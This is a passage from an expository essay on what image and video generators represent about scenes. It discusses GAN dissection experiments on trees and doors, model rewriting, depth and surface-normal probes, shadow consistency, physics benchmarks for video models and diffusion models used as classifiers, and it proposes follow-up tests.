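### From layer 4 to the picture

Measurements inside the generator avoid that problem. Bau and colleagues forced the door units on at single positions in layer 4 and compared each later layer with what it would otherwise have computed. For a layer with *N* units, the average relative change is

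$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} \frac{|r'_u - r_u|}{m_u}$$

where $r_u$ is the unit's normal value, $r'_u$ its value after the push, and $m_u$ its average magnitude. Dividing by $m_u$ keeps units with large values from dominating the result.

The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. At layer 14, the last layer before the colours, it was larger when the push was near a building than when it was near trees or sky. So the shortage of doors in the sky is not just a failure to recognize them.

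In their summary of the work, Bau and colleagues say that later layers can "veto" a door that doesn't suit its surroundings. They also admit that they can't explain why a door cannot be inserted in the sky or how the later layers suppress the signal. "Veto" suggests that those layers have learned to reject such doors, but a much simpler mechanism would have the same effect. Suppose a unit in layer 5 adds a door signal to a wall signal, subtracts 5, and divides the result by five if it is negative, as this network does. Forcing the door on raises the door signal from 0 to 3:

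| Place | Wall signal | Unit before the push | Unit after the push | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 4 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Sky | 0 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

The same push has almost four times as much effect on the building as on the sky. This hypothetical unit has no rule against doors in the sky, but its value rises little unless there is a wall as well as a door. Several layers of such units could leave nothing visible in the sky.

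Training can teach later layers to correct a mistake only if the earlier layers sometimes make it. Researchers could check how often the door units are strongly active in the sky region of ordinary pictures. If this is fairly common and no door appears, the later layers have probably learned to suppress the door. If it never happens, the later layers probably just weren't trained on that combination.

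### Objects that resist removal

The 2018 paper also used ablation to test what belongs in a scene. In a conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues identified 20 units for each of five kinds of object and switched off each set in 1,000 pictures. Most of the pixels showing people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. In a bedroom generator, windows were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in the conference rooms.

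Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the network has learned that the scene almost requires it. In a conference room, for example, curtains are optional but chairs are almost essential. They also note that modern building codes require bedrooms to have windows, and say that the GAN "seems to have caught on to that pattern".

But the network has never had access to a building code. At most it has learned that photographs of bedrooms usually contain windows, but an object can be common without being required. Some objects may also be harder to remove because more units draw them. If curtains depend on 20 units and chairs on 60, switching off 20 removes all the units that draw curtains but only a third of those that draw chairs. These numbers are realistic, since 65 units matched sofas in the living-room generator. A network might use many units for chairs because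 chairs are frequent or varied, without treating them as necessary.

To test the hypothesis, researchers could switch off every unit that matches chairs. If chairs still appeared around the tables, the later layers would have to be inferring them from the rest of the room. That would be much better evidence that the network treats chairs as part of a conference room. Researchers could also count how many bedrooms the unmodified generator produces without a window. If a quarter have none, windows are optional for this generator, even if they are hard to remove.

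If the hypothesis is right, trees should be easy to remove, because a church doesn't need them. Yet switching off 20 tree units removed only about half of the tree pixels. Those units were chosen by IoU rather than by search, so the comparison with curtains isn't strict. Still, the result suggests that objects can be hard to remove for reasons other than being required.

### The missing experiment with trees

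The published numbers cover where doors can be added, but not trees. The 2018 paper shows a few examples of inserted trees, and the caption says that the same units produce different trees that suit their surroundings. These examples show that forcing the units on can create trees, but not how often this works or whether it works on a roof.

The church generator could settle this with tools that already exist. Researchers would force the tree units on at every position in several thousand pictures and sort the results by what had been there before. The possible findings might look like this:

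| Place | Units for trees, and the later layers tie trees to the ground | Units for trees, with no tie to any place | Units for leafy texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | A new tree | A new tree | Longer grass or a bush |
| Roof | Nothing, or the top of a tree behind the building | A tree on the roof | Moss or creeper |
| Open sky | Nothing | A floating tree | Loose foliage |
| Water | Nothing, or a reflection | A tree standing on the water | Floating weed |

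Locations need more careful sorting for trees than for doors, because a treetop normally has sky around it. Sky just above a row of trees is a good place for more tree, so the researchers have to separate it from open sky. One cell of layer 4 covers only an eighth of the picture's width and height, which is small for a tree, so they should also try blocks of several cells.

People should label the results, since the segmentation network is least reliable on strange pictures, and they should record whether each tree has a trunk that reaches the ground. As a control, the researchers could force on 20 random units to see the effect of any change of that size. If no trees appeared in the open sky, the reason could still be that the inputs were unfamiliar to the generator. Trees on roofs would be easier to interpret, because they would show that the generator can draw a tree without the ground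 beneath it.

### Trees growing out of towers

Bau, Liu and colleagues produced something close to that result in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020). They edited StyleGANv2, a later GAN trained on the same collection of church photographs, so that it generated images of trees growing out of towers.

They treat one layer of the generator as a memory. The values that arrive at one position form a key *k*, and the layer's weights *W* turn it into a small pattern of new values, $v \approx Wk$. Similar places in different pictures have similar keys, so the tops of towers have roughly one key in common. A user copies a tree from one picture, pastes it onto a tower in another, and marks a few more places where the change should apply. The method then looks for new weights that produce the tree pattern for the tower key $k_*$ and disturb the other stored patterns as little as possible. If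 the layer is linear, the solution is

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Here *C* summarizes how large the keys' features usually are and how they vary together, and Λ determines what to add. Real layers aren't linear, so the researchers kept the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ and found Λ by optimization.

The factor $C^{-1}$ limits how far the edit spreads. A place with key *k* receives the change in proportion to $k_*^\top C^{-1}k$. Suppose keys have only two features, "stone" and "tower top", which are uncorrelated and have average squares of 10 and 1. If the edit targets a stone tower top, with key $k_* = (1, 1)$, the product there is 1/10 + 1 = 1.1. For a plain stone wall, with key (1, 0), it is 0.1, so the wall receives only about 9 percent of the change that the tower top does.

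In one test, Bau and colleagues replaced domes with trees and measured the effect on 10,000 pictures. They report in a table that 48.65 percent of dome pixels became trees, although in the text they describe the measure as dome pixels that stopped being domes. When they retrained all the network's weights on the example instead, the figure was 10.16 percent and the rest of the picture changed far more. Replacing domes with spires was easier, at 92.03 percent.

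This suggests why the door failed to appear in the sky. The insertion test changed 20 of the 512 units at a position and left the other 492 at their values for sky. The editing method copies the whole pattern of a real tree, so the later layers receive nothing that contradicts it. Someone could test this explanation on the church GAN by copying all 512 values from a door into the sky. If a door then appeared, the earlier failure would have been due to the conflict between the door and sky values.

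The edit also shows that StyleGANv2 can draw a tree on a tower, even though its training pictures probably don't include one. Where it usually puts trees depends at least partly on a link between kinds of place and patterns, and changing one layer can replace that link. Bau and colleagues conclude that the network has separate rules for trees and for towers, which can be connected in a new way. Evans's generality constraint requires separable parts, among other things, but here a person thought of the combination and rewrote the weights to produce it.

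Bau and colleagues made a similar edit to a Progressive GAN that draws kitchens. Normally, adding windows to the kitchen walls makes reflections appear on shiny tabletops, and removing the windows weakens the reflections. Using 15 pairs of scenes, they found a change in a single direction of one layer's weights that reverses this, so that adding windows dims the table. The original link connects distant parts of a picture, so it is more than a match between neighbouring textures. But a single edit reversed it, whereas a person's belief that windows light up a table is tied to beliefs about shadows and lamps and is hard to reverse alone. A good follow-up would check whether the edited network still draws shadows correctly.

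### Asking for new combinations

A tester can ask a model that takes prompts for a tree on a tower. If the model draws one, it can combine the two, but if it fails, the failure may come from how it uses the prompt. Park, Okawa and colleagues studied this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) by training small diffusion models on pictures of coloured shapes. The training data included large red, large blue and small red circles, and the models were then asked to draw a small blue one.

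Early in training, the models drew something close to one of the combinations they had been trained on. After about 8,000 training steps, some drew small blue circles almost every time, while others kept failing. Park and colleagues then strengthened the signal for blue, either in the model's internal representation of the prompt or in the prompt itself. With either method, all the models succeeded from about 6,000 steps, but not earlier. So all the models developed the ability to combine size and colour at about the same time, but some could not use it when given an ordinary prompt.

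The captions mattered too. Park and colleagues give the example of an image model that draws a red strawberry when prompted for a yellow one. People seldom write "red strawberry", so the word "strawberry" may come to include the colour. To test this, they removed the word "red" from some training prompts for red triangles, then asked the model for a blue triangle. As they removed it from more prompts, the triangle changed from blue to purple to red.

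The same is probably true of trees as of strawberries. Hardly anyone writes "a tree growing in the ground", so a model could learn "tree" as a word for a tree and the ground beneath it. It would then put trees in the right place without having separate information about trees and places. However, these experiments used very simple pictures. With photographs of faces, the models had not learned to draw women with hats from a prompt after two million steps, but changing the models internally did produce them.

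The same sort of interference affects placement in full scenes. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, asked for a butterfly in a beehive and often got a butterfly on a flower. They call this a contextual contradiction. A butterfly could be in a beehive, but the model associates butterflies with flowers, which don't fit in one. GPT-4o, which can interpret images, rated how well each result matched its prompt on a scale from 20 to 100. The diffusion model FLUX averaged 93.5 on simple, ordinary prompts, 57.2 on 40 contradictory ones, and 44.3 on 100 prompts chosen for their difficulty.

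Huberman and colleagues raised the last two scores to 66.2 and 62.1 without retraining. A diffusion model sets the layout of an image in its early steps, so their method starts with an easier prompt for something of similar shape, such as a pillow fort in a bedroom, and switches partway to the real prompt, a camping tent in a bedroom. The image model could evidently draw much of what it had previously failed to draw. But a language model chose the substitute prompts, so some of the knowledge of what could replace a tent came from outside the image model. Poor substitutes caused 63.3 percent of the remaining failures, and limits of the image model, such as trouble drawing an empty swimming pool, caused 33.3 percent.

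*RADIANCE* (2026) describes the same problem for unusual attributes. A model asked for a dolphin with thorns may leave out the thorns, even though it can draw each one separately, because ordinary dolphins are much more common in its training data.

More recent models still do worse on rare combinations, but the gap can be small. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 113 rare pairs of concepts and on common pairs. A vision-language model scored the pictures from 0 to 1. Common pairs scored between 0.92 and 0.99, and rare pairs between 0.80 and 0.90. The models did much worse on prompts that change a law of nature and state the visible result. The open models scored 0.29 to 0.44 on these prompts and 0.74 to 0.88 on matching prompts about the real world. Nano Banana Pro, a closed model from Google, fell from 0.95 to 0.67.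 Replacing the names of things with descriptions raised the open models' scores by only 0.01 to 0.09, so the models' associations with particular nouns explain only a little of the problem.

Some researchers now use image models to make unlikely pictures for testing other systems. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) includes a prompt for a small wooden boat inside a modern bathroom. Such pictures can be hard to produce. The prompts in *CDH-Bench* (2026) work against the generator's common-sense bias by spelling out the parts of the scene and their positions, with some repetition, and people check the results. Anyone who reports that a model can or can't put a tree on a roof should therefore say how many prompts they tried and how detailed the prompts were.

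Such a test also needs ordinary scenes for comparison. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) found that spatial reasoning is the main weakness of current image models, even in common real-world scenes. If a model can't reliably put a tree to the left of a church, its failure to put one on the roof isn't evidence about its concept of a tree.

### Rare places and impossible places

Statistics about what appears together could produce most of these results. *DOS* (2025) measures how often two objects share a caption with

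$$J = \frac{\text{captions that mention both}}{\text{captions that mention at least one}}$$

Objects with different usual backgrounds had much lower values, and the study attributes part of the models' failures to this. A network that had learned only such frequencies would put trees on lawns and have trouble putting them on towers. To that extent, a model's failure to put a door in the sky is weak evidence of knowledge about doors.

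A better test would compare placements that are equally rare in captions but differ in whether a tree could grow there. Trees grow on flat roofs with enough soil and in roofless church ruins, but not out of a pane of glass or the surface of a lake. The prompts could resemble those in *DCR* (2026), which asks for a lighthouse in a grassy meadow and a canoe in a dry canyon. If a model draws the possible and impossible placements equally well, frequency is probably all that limits it. If it does better with the possible ones, or adds soil and a planter to a rooftop tree without being asked, it has learned something about what trees need. Floating trees are popular in fantasy art, so researchers would have to match the placements by counting captions instead of guessing which ones are rare.

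## Testing for what a photograph does not show

A photograph shows one side of a tree, above the ground, at one moment. It leaves out the back of the trunk, whatever stands behind the crown, the roots, and how the tree looked last winter. A generator can have information about these things only if its training combined information from many different photographs, such as photographs of walls with trees in front of them and walls without trees.

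### Walls behind the trees

When Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 tree units, the church generator drew walls and windows where the trees had been. They take this as strong evidence that the generator models more of the scene than the visible pixels. They think it had already computed the hidden part of the building, and that removing the trees only revealed it.

Another possible explanation is that the model did not represent a wall behind the tree until the tree was removed. The later layers have learned to turn whatever reaches them into a plausible church, so they may fill a gap between two stretches of wall with more wall. Photo-editing software similarly fills in sand when a user erases a person from a beach photo, even though the photo did not record what was behind that person.

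After the ablation, the picture depends on the other 492 units of layer 4. According to Bau and colleagues, the values of these units at the tree's position already specify a wall, whereas on the rival reading the later layers fill in the wall based on the values around the tree.

The design of the network limits how far such an inference can reach. Information can travel only one cell of the grid per layer, and the cells get smaller in later layers. From layer 5 to layer 14, it can travel at most

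$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{32}\right) \approx 1.9$$

cells of layer 4, or just under a quarter of the picture's width. If a tree covers more than half the picture in both directions, nothing from its surroundings can reach its centre after layer 4. If a window appeared there when the tree units were off, the values at that position must have determined it.

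Few trees are that large, but researchers could test smaller ones using two pictures with a tree in the same place, one in front of a brick tower and the other in front of a plain white wall. They would switch off the tree units in both, then copy the other 492 values at the tree's position from the brick picture into the white one. If bricks appeared in the white wall, those values held the information about what was behind the tree. If the white wall continued, the later layers were filling the gap.

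I expect a mixed result. The cells of layer 4 are large, so a cell at the edge of a tree has to carry information about both the tree and the wall. Layer 4 may therefore coarsely represent a building behind the leaves, while the later layers add the windows because walls usually have them.

### How a probe finds depth

To find out whether a network has information that a picture doesn't show, researchers often train a probe, a small extra model that predicts a property from the network's internal values. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of a layer's units, like the rule for usable information about trees, but uses the sum itself as the estimate, for example of the depth at that position. Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the network, until the estimates are close to known depths. The researchers then test the probe on pictures they didn't use for training.

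Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used probes on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a diffusion model trained without depth information. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617, after discarding those with distorted objects or no depth, among others. They used MiDaS, a network that estimates relative depth from a finished picture, to label the depths, and a similar network to mark the object that stands out most from its background. They trained the probes on 246 pictures and tested them on the other 371.

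The measure for depth is the root mean squared error, where lower is better. The measure for the object is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two regions share divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 means the regions match exactly.

| What the probe reads | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 | Object overlap, step 5 | Object overlap, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
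| The diffusion model | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| The network that converts its output to pixels | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| An untrained copy of the diffusion model (best result) | not given | 0.95 | not given | 0.30 |

The untrained copy is a control for accidental fits. A layer has hundreds of units, and a probe might find some combination that fits the labels by chance. If that were the explanation, a probe on the copy's random weights should have done about as well. At step 5, the probe could already recover the layout of a hotel room, although a person can make out very little in the half-made picture and MiDaS could not estimate depth from it until step 11.

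A successful probe shows that the information is there in a simple form, but the information may be about a proxy for depth. In most photographs, things near the bottom are closer than things near the top, so a probe that recovered only height in the picture would predict depth fairly well. A branch hanging over the photographer would be a good test, because it is near but high up. The labels have a similar weakness, since they are MiDaS's estimates from the picture. If MiDaS relies on a proxy, the probe will learn it too.

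Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the depth information, since a successful probe does not prove that it does. They shifted each depth map by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. During the first three steps of generation, they adjusted the model's internal values until the probe's estimate matched the shifted map, and then let the model finish the picture. Over 1,855 attempts, the median error between the requested depth and the depth in the new picture was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original picture. The values that the probe reads therefore help determine the picture.

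But shifting a depth map also shifts the outlines of everything in it, so the intervention may have given the model the positions of things and not their distances. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing distance, Chen and colleagues copied an object's depth profile to a second place and increased its distance in stages. A second object appeared there, and in some pictures it became blurrier as the distance grew, as a distant object does when the camera focuses on a near one. They edited these maps by hand and give no overall figures.

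Probes could also help settle the dispute about hidden walls. Researchers could train a probe on the church generator to predict windows from the 492 other units, using places without trees. They would then apply it, layer by layer, to places in the unaltered picture where a tree covers the building. If the probe predicted the windows that appear after ablation, and did better than a probe given only the surroundings, the generator would have computed those windows behind the tree.

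### Surfaces and light

The colour of a patch of bark in a photograph depends on the bark and on the light. Albedo is the share of light that a surface reflects, shading is how much light reaches it, and the brightness of the patch is roughly the product of the two. Bark with an albedo of 0.4 has a brightness of 0.4 in the sun, where the shading is 1, and 0.12 in the shade, where the shading is 0.3. To recognise both patches as the same bark, a viewer has to separate albedo from shading. A surface normal is the direction a surface faces at a given point, and on a round trunk it turns steadily from one edge to the other.

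Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, found a way to make a GAN output such maps itself. StyleGAN first turns its random numbers into a list of values *w* that controls every layer. For each property *c*, they looked for a single list of changes $d_c$ such that

$$G(w) \text{ is a picture and } G(w + d_c) \text{ is the map of } c \text{ for that picture}$$

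The same $d_c$ has to work for every picture. The researchers typically searched for it with about 2,000 generated bedroom pictures, though 200 were often enough, and they did not change the generator's weights. The search worked for normals, depth, albedo and shading. They searched for albedo and shading separately, but multiplying the two maps together came close to reproducing the original picture.

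StyleGAN's depth maps differed from those of ZoeDepth, a depth-estimating network, by 0.102 on average, while the maps of other depth estimators differed by 0.124 to 0.139. But this comparison favored StyleGAN, because the search had used ZoeDepth's maps as its target and nobody had fitted the other estimators to them in this way. For normals, StyleGAN did worse than the specialized networks even with this advantage.

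The study also needs a harder control. Bhattad and colleagues looked for a change that swaps the left and right halves of a picture and did not find one, so StyleGAN can't produce just any transformation this way. But swapping the halves moves the outlines, which making a depth map doesn't require. A fairer control would keep the outlines and give each kind of object an arbitrary shade of grey. If some $d_c$ could do that too, the method would show how flexibly StyleGAN can recolour a scene, and its depth maps would be weaker evidence about depth.

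Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, extended the search to other designs, including Stable Diffusion. They allowed small changes to the weights. A layer that normally multiplies its input *a* by a matrix *W* instead computes

$$o = Wa + W_uW_la$$

where $W_u$ and $W_l$ are narrow matrices with few entries. Training adjusts only these, a technique called low-rank adaptation. With extra weights amounting to less than 1 percent of the model, nearly all the generators produced maps of normals, depth, albedo and shading. As few as 250 labelled pictures gave credible normals from Stable Diffusion.

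Researchers who change a network's weights may be teaching it what they hoped to find. To check this, Du and colleagues repeated the training on a randomly initialized copy of Stable Diffusion's network, which failed to produce surface normals. Better generators also tended to give better maps of normals. The learning must therefore draw on something from the original training, but not necessarily on an existing map. DINOv2, a network that doesn't generate pictures, did about as well after similar training, with a median error of 13.7 degrees on real photographs, compared with 12.5 for Stable Diffusion. Both networks may just have general-purpose visual features from which normals are easy to learn. Du and colleagues say it remains unclear how generators use the information when they make a picture.

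The two kinds of readout also gave different results for surface normals. A simple probe on Stable Diffusion predicted them with a mean error of about 28 degrees, regardless of the number of examples, while low-rank adaptation reached 20 degrees with 4,000 examples. Du and colleagues suggest that the information about normals is spread across the network. If so, it does not meet the standard of usable information in a single layer, though information about depth seems to.

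All of these maps describe only the visible front of things. An oak would have the same depth map if its trunk were a hollow plaster shell, open at the back. Testing for the far side requires another viewpoint. Researchers could prompt a video model to show a tree as the camera circles it once, then check whether new bark keeps coming into view, the trunk keeps a believable thickness, and a knot that faced the camera at the start reappears at the end.

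### Shadows that disagree

A tree's shadow is a good test of light because it depends on the shape of the tree, the slope of the ground and the position of the sun. In a photograph, a straight line from the tip of a shadow through the point that cast it leads to the sun, even if the sun is outside the frame. The lines for a tree and a steeple beside it should therefore meet at the sun. When the sun is behind the camera, the lines should instead meet at the point directly opposite the sun. Lines that are parallel in the world, such as the edges of a long wall, should also meet at a single vanishing point.

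In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested whether generated pictures follow these rules. They first used a classifier with access to the pixels to remove the easy cases, such as pictures with telltale textures. They then trained other classifiers to tell generated pictures from real photographs without access to the pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight lines, and another only an estimate of the direction of perspective at each point.

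The score is the area under the curve (AUC). As with the score for Herrnstein's pigeons, guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97. On indoor pictures where the pixel classifier did no better than chance, the classifier that received only lines scored 0.82. The classifiers were trained on pictures from one generator, Kandinsky 3, but also worked on pictures from others, including Stable Diffusion XL, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly.

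These scores show that the geometry of generated pictures differs from that of real photographs, but a difference need not be an error. Sarkar and colleagues took many of their real outdoor scenes from driving videos, captioned them automatically, and gave the captions to the generators. A caption such as "a street with cars" doesn't mention the view through a windscreen, so a classifier could learn to recognize that view without learning anything about faulty perspective. They also tested recent photographs from social media and other online sources, which makes this less likely. Heat maps of the areas that influenced the classifiers give more direct evidence. In one picture, the map highlights two chairs whose shadows imply different light sources.

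A model can have an internal depth map and still draw shadows that are inconsistent with each other. The map can be good enough to put a tree in front of a church but too rough to make the edges of a long wall converge. Sarkar and colleagues point out that correct shadows and perspective require details far apart in the picture to match closely. They suspect that more data won't fix the errors and that generators need a different structure.

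They also ended their title with "for now". The generators they tested date from 2023, so the scores don't show whether a 2026 model still makes these mistakes. Du and colleagues found that better generators give better maps, which is a reason to expect some improvement. To check a current model, one could generate a hundred images of sunny churchyards, draw a line from the tip of each shadow through the top of the tree or steeple that casts it, and measure how far the lines in each image miss a common point. The same measurement on real photographs would show how much of the error comes from drawing the lines.

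### The same tree later

The church generator makes single pictures, so a test of whether it represents change over time would have to rely on indirect signs. Video models can show a tree falling or losing its leaves.

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that tests video models on real events. The team filmed 66 scenarios involving solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism, each twice and from three angles. A model received the beginning of a scene and generated the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move. A score of 100 percent means the generated video is as close to the real one as the two real takes are to each other.

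The best model, VideoPoet, scored 29.5 percent. Sora scored about 10 percent, although its videos were the hardest for a vision-language model to tell from real ones. Realistic appearance and realistic motion were therefore largely unrelated. The scoring is strict, since a video also loses points if the camera drifts or a ball rolls in a slightly different but believable direction. The results cover models available at the start of 2025, and newer models would have to be tested separately.

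With real videos, it is hard to know what a model's training data included. Kang and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training their own video models on simple simulated scenes, such as balls that roll, collide or fly through the air. The models predicted the motion almost perfectly when the speeds and sizes were within the range of the training videos. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times as large, and neither bigger models nor more data fixed this.

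The mistakes suggest that the models found the most similar training video and imitated it, giving most weight to colour, then size, speed and shape. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square. This resembles the exemplar theory of concepts. A model that worked this way could produce an excellent video of an ordinary oak in the wind but fail with an oak ten times the usual height.

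Kang and colleagues also found that training on more varied combinations of objects greatly reduced the number of physically impossible videos. Large commercial models train on far more varied data than this, so a small model's failures don't show that a large one will fail in the same way.

Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Video Models are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners*. They tested Google's Veo 3 on tasks it had not been specifically trained for, giving it a starting picture and an instruction each time, and analysed 18,384 videos. Some tasks concerned physics, such as which objects float, which burn, and how things fall with and without air. Veo 3 often produced the right outcome. For most of these tasks, Wiedemer and colleagues made 12 attempts and took any success as a sign that the model has the ability. That is a reasonable way to look for abilities, but too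 generous a test of what a model usually does. A model that picks between two outcomes at random will almost certainly be right at least once in 12 attempts.

A good test for trees would use a fact that few videos show. Trees grow taller at the tips of their shoots, so a nail in the trunk at chest height is still at chest height 20 years later, although the trunk around it has thickened. A tester could give a video model a picture of a young oak with a nail in it and ask for a time-lapse of the next 20 years. If the model just enlarges the tree, the nail will rise. If the nail stays at the same height in most attempts, and the result holds for pines and for rings painted on the trunk, the model probably has some information about how trees grow.

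### Four requests for a tree

Nearly every tree has roots, but almost no photographs of trees show them. *Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) shows four relevant pictures from GPT-4o. The first request was simply for a picture of a tree. Another began with the statement that the user was from Iran, another was in Persian, and the last began with the statement that everything in the world is connected.

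According to *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Haghighi had imagined a tree with roots. The first picture showed a solitary trunk with spreading branches. Mentioning Iran produced stereotypical Iranian patterns and a desert, but still no roots. The roots appeared only after the statement about connection. The paper describes the outputs as having no visible roots, presumably meaning only the earlier pictures.

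Haghighi and colleagues are interested in ontologies, which they explain as what people allow themselves to think or talk about, rather than in whether GPT-4o has the concept of a tree. A picture that shows a tree as an isolated trunk may lead people to overlook the fungi and neighbouring trees that it exchanges water and nutrients with. They argue that more varied training data won't be enough, because other ways of thinking stay relatively hidden even when the data includes them. They describe the work as a kind of thought experiment and do not offer the four pictures as a measurement. Most of their evidence comes from 14 written questions to four chatbots.

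A missing root could mean that the model has no information about roots, or only that it follows the way people usually depict trees. A botanist who draws a tree on a birthday card will probably leave out the roots too. The last picture supports the second explanation, since the model drew roots without anyone mentioning them. But the model may have been following another convention. Posters about nature and family often use a tree with large roots as a symbol of connection, so the word "connected" could have been enough to produce them.

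It is also uncertain which model made the association. Until March 2025, ChatGPT's language model wrote a prompt for such requests and sent it to a separate image model, DALL-E 3. The paper appeared in April, so its pictures were probably made this way, and GPT-4o may have included roots in the prompt. A language model's association between connection and roots is weak evidence about an image model's concept of a tree.

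A better test would describe a situation in which roots must be visible, without mentioning them or suggesting a symbol. The tester could ask for a photograph of an oak blown over in a storm, a young tree being moved from the nursery to its planting hole, or a pine on a riverbank after a flood has washed away the soil. An image model that has learned only how trees usually look might show the fallen oak with a trunk that ends cleanly, as if someone had sawn it down.

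The tester can also check the shape of the roots. Illustrations often show them mirroring the crown, as deep as the branches are high. Most real roots spread sideways in the top metre or so of soil, and a fallen tree often lifts a broad, shallow plate of earth. A model that drew deep, mirrored roots even on the fallen oak would be repeating a convention of illustrators, but one that drew the shallow plate might still be copying photographs of fallen trees. To make copying less likely, the tester could ask for something rarer, such as an oak that has tipped over on a thin layer of soil above a car park.

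### What the generator leaves out

Four pictures can't show whether a model left something out as a matter of style or because it can't draw it. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes a more systematic test. The researchers ran a segmentation network on thousands of real and generated pictures and compared how much of each kind of object it found. A Progressive GAN trained on pictures of churches drew too few people, cars and fences.

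To find out whether the generator could draw these things at all, the researchers took real photographs and searched for internal values that would make it reproduce them as closely as possible. The generator reproduced buildings fairly well. It often left out people and vehicles completely, rather than drawing them badly, and put plausible background in their place.

The discriminator does little to prevent such omissions, because a church with nobody in front of it is a realistic picture. The omission becomes obvious only across thousands of pictures, so a generator can leave out a difficult object altogether and still produce convincing individual images. The result is also relevant to the hidden walls. Where a person in the photograph had covered part of a church, the generator sometimes drew the church instead, although the photograph did not show the wall behind the person. This makes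 it more plausible that the generator routinely fills gaps.

The church generator passes the simple version of this test for trees, since it draws plenty of them. But the total area of trees could be right even if one kind were nearly absent. For example, 20 percent of the trees in the training photographs might be bare, compared with only 2 percent in the generated pictures. People would again have to do the counting. Researchers could then try to make the generator reproduce photographs of bare trees. If the closest match they found had leaves on the branches, or showed an empty wall instead of the tree, the generator would be missing part of what trees look like over a year, however good its summer trees were.

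## Testing whether the knowledge can be used for anything but drawing

Most people can recognize an oak, answer questions about it and work out that it will shade the vegetable bed, but they draw it badly. An image generator draws the oak well but does none of these other tasks, because it is trained only to make pictures. If the information it uses to draw can also be used for other tasks, that is evidence of something more general than a drawing skill.

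### Classifying photographs with a diffusion model

A text-to-image diffusion model can also label photographs without any retraining. It learned to predict the noise in captioned photographs, and a correct caption makes the noise easier to predict. If the caption mentions a tree, for example, a dark smear in the noisy picture is probably a trunk. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) based their labelling method on this in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*. Jaini and colleagues used essentially the same method to measure shape bias.

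The procedure starts by choosing a noise level *t* and a random noise pattern $\epsilon$, and mixing the noise with the photograph *x*:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is almost nothing else. The model then predicts the noise once for each candidate caption *c*. After *N* such mixes, the answer is the caption with the lowest average error:

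$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \epsilon_i - \epsilon_\theta(x_{t_i}, c) \rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction. By Bayes' theorem, if all the captions are equally likely beforehand, the best caption is the one that makes the photograph most probable, and a low average error approximates a high probability.

Suppose the photograph shows an oak and the captions are "a photo of a tree" and "a photo of an ivy-covered wall". With invented errors, four mixes might give:

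| Mix | Error with "tree" | Error with "ivy-covered wall" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.213 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.247 | 0.246 | −0.001 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.185 | 0.004 |
| Average | 0.2005 | 0.2025 | 0.002 |

The tree caption has a slightly lower average error, although its error is higher on mix 3. The errors depend much more on the noise than on the caption, so the test has to use the same mixes for both captions. If it used only mixes 1 and 3 for the tree caption and only mixes 2 and 4 for the ivy caption, the average errors would be 0.2285 and 0.1755, and the test would choose ivy. Li and colleagues found the same effect with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, and captions naming that breed and the similar Samoyed. The errors varied greatly from one noise pattern to another, but the difference between the captions was much steadier.

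A moderate amount of noise is the most informative. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) illustrate why in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, where they had a model denoise pictures under a right and a wrong caption. With very little noise, the two captions gave nearly the same result. With a lot of noise, the model replaced the original picture with whatever the caption described. The caption changed the picture while leaving its structure in place only when the amount of noise was moderate.

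Li and colleagues tested the method with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and compared it with two versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The figures are percentages of correct labels:

| | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion as a classifier | 61.4 | 87.3 | 66.3 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 58.2 | 85.4 | 65.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 76.8 | 94.6 | 79.9 |

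Random guessing would score 0.1 percent on ImageNet. Stable Diffusion beat the smaller CLIP model at the task CLIP was built for, but the larger CLIP model did much better than both. The comparison is rough because the models learned from different data. It may also understate what Stable Diffusion can do, since only 3.4 percent of the ImageNet test pictures would have passed the filters that selected Stable Diffusion's training data.

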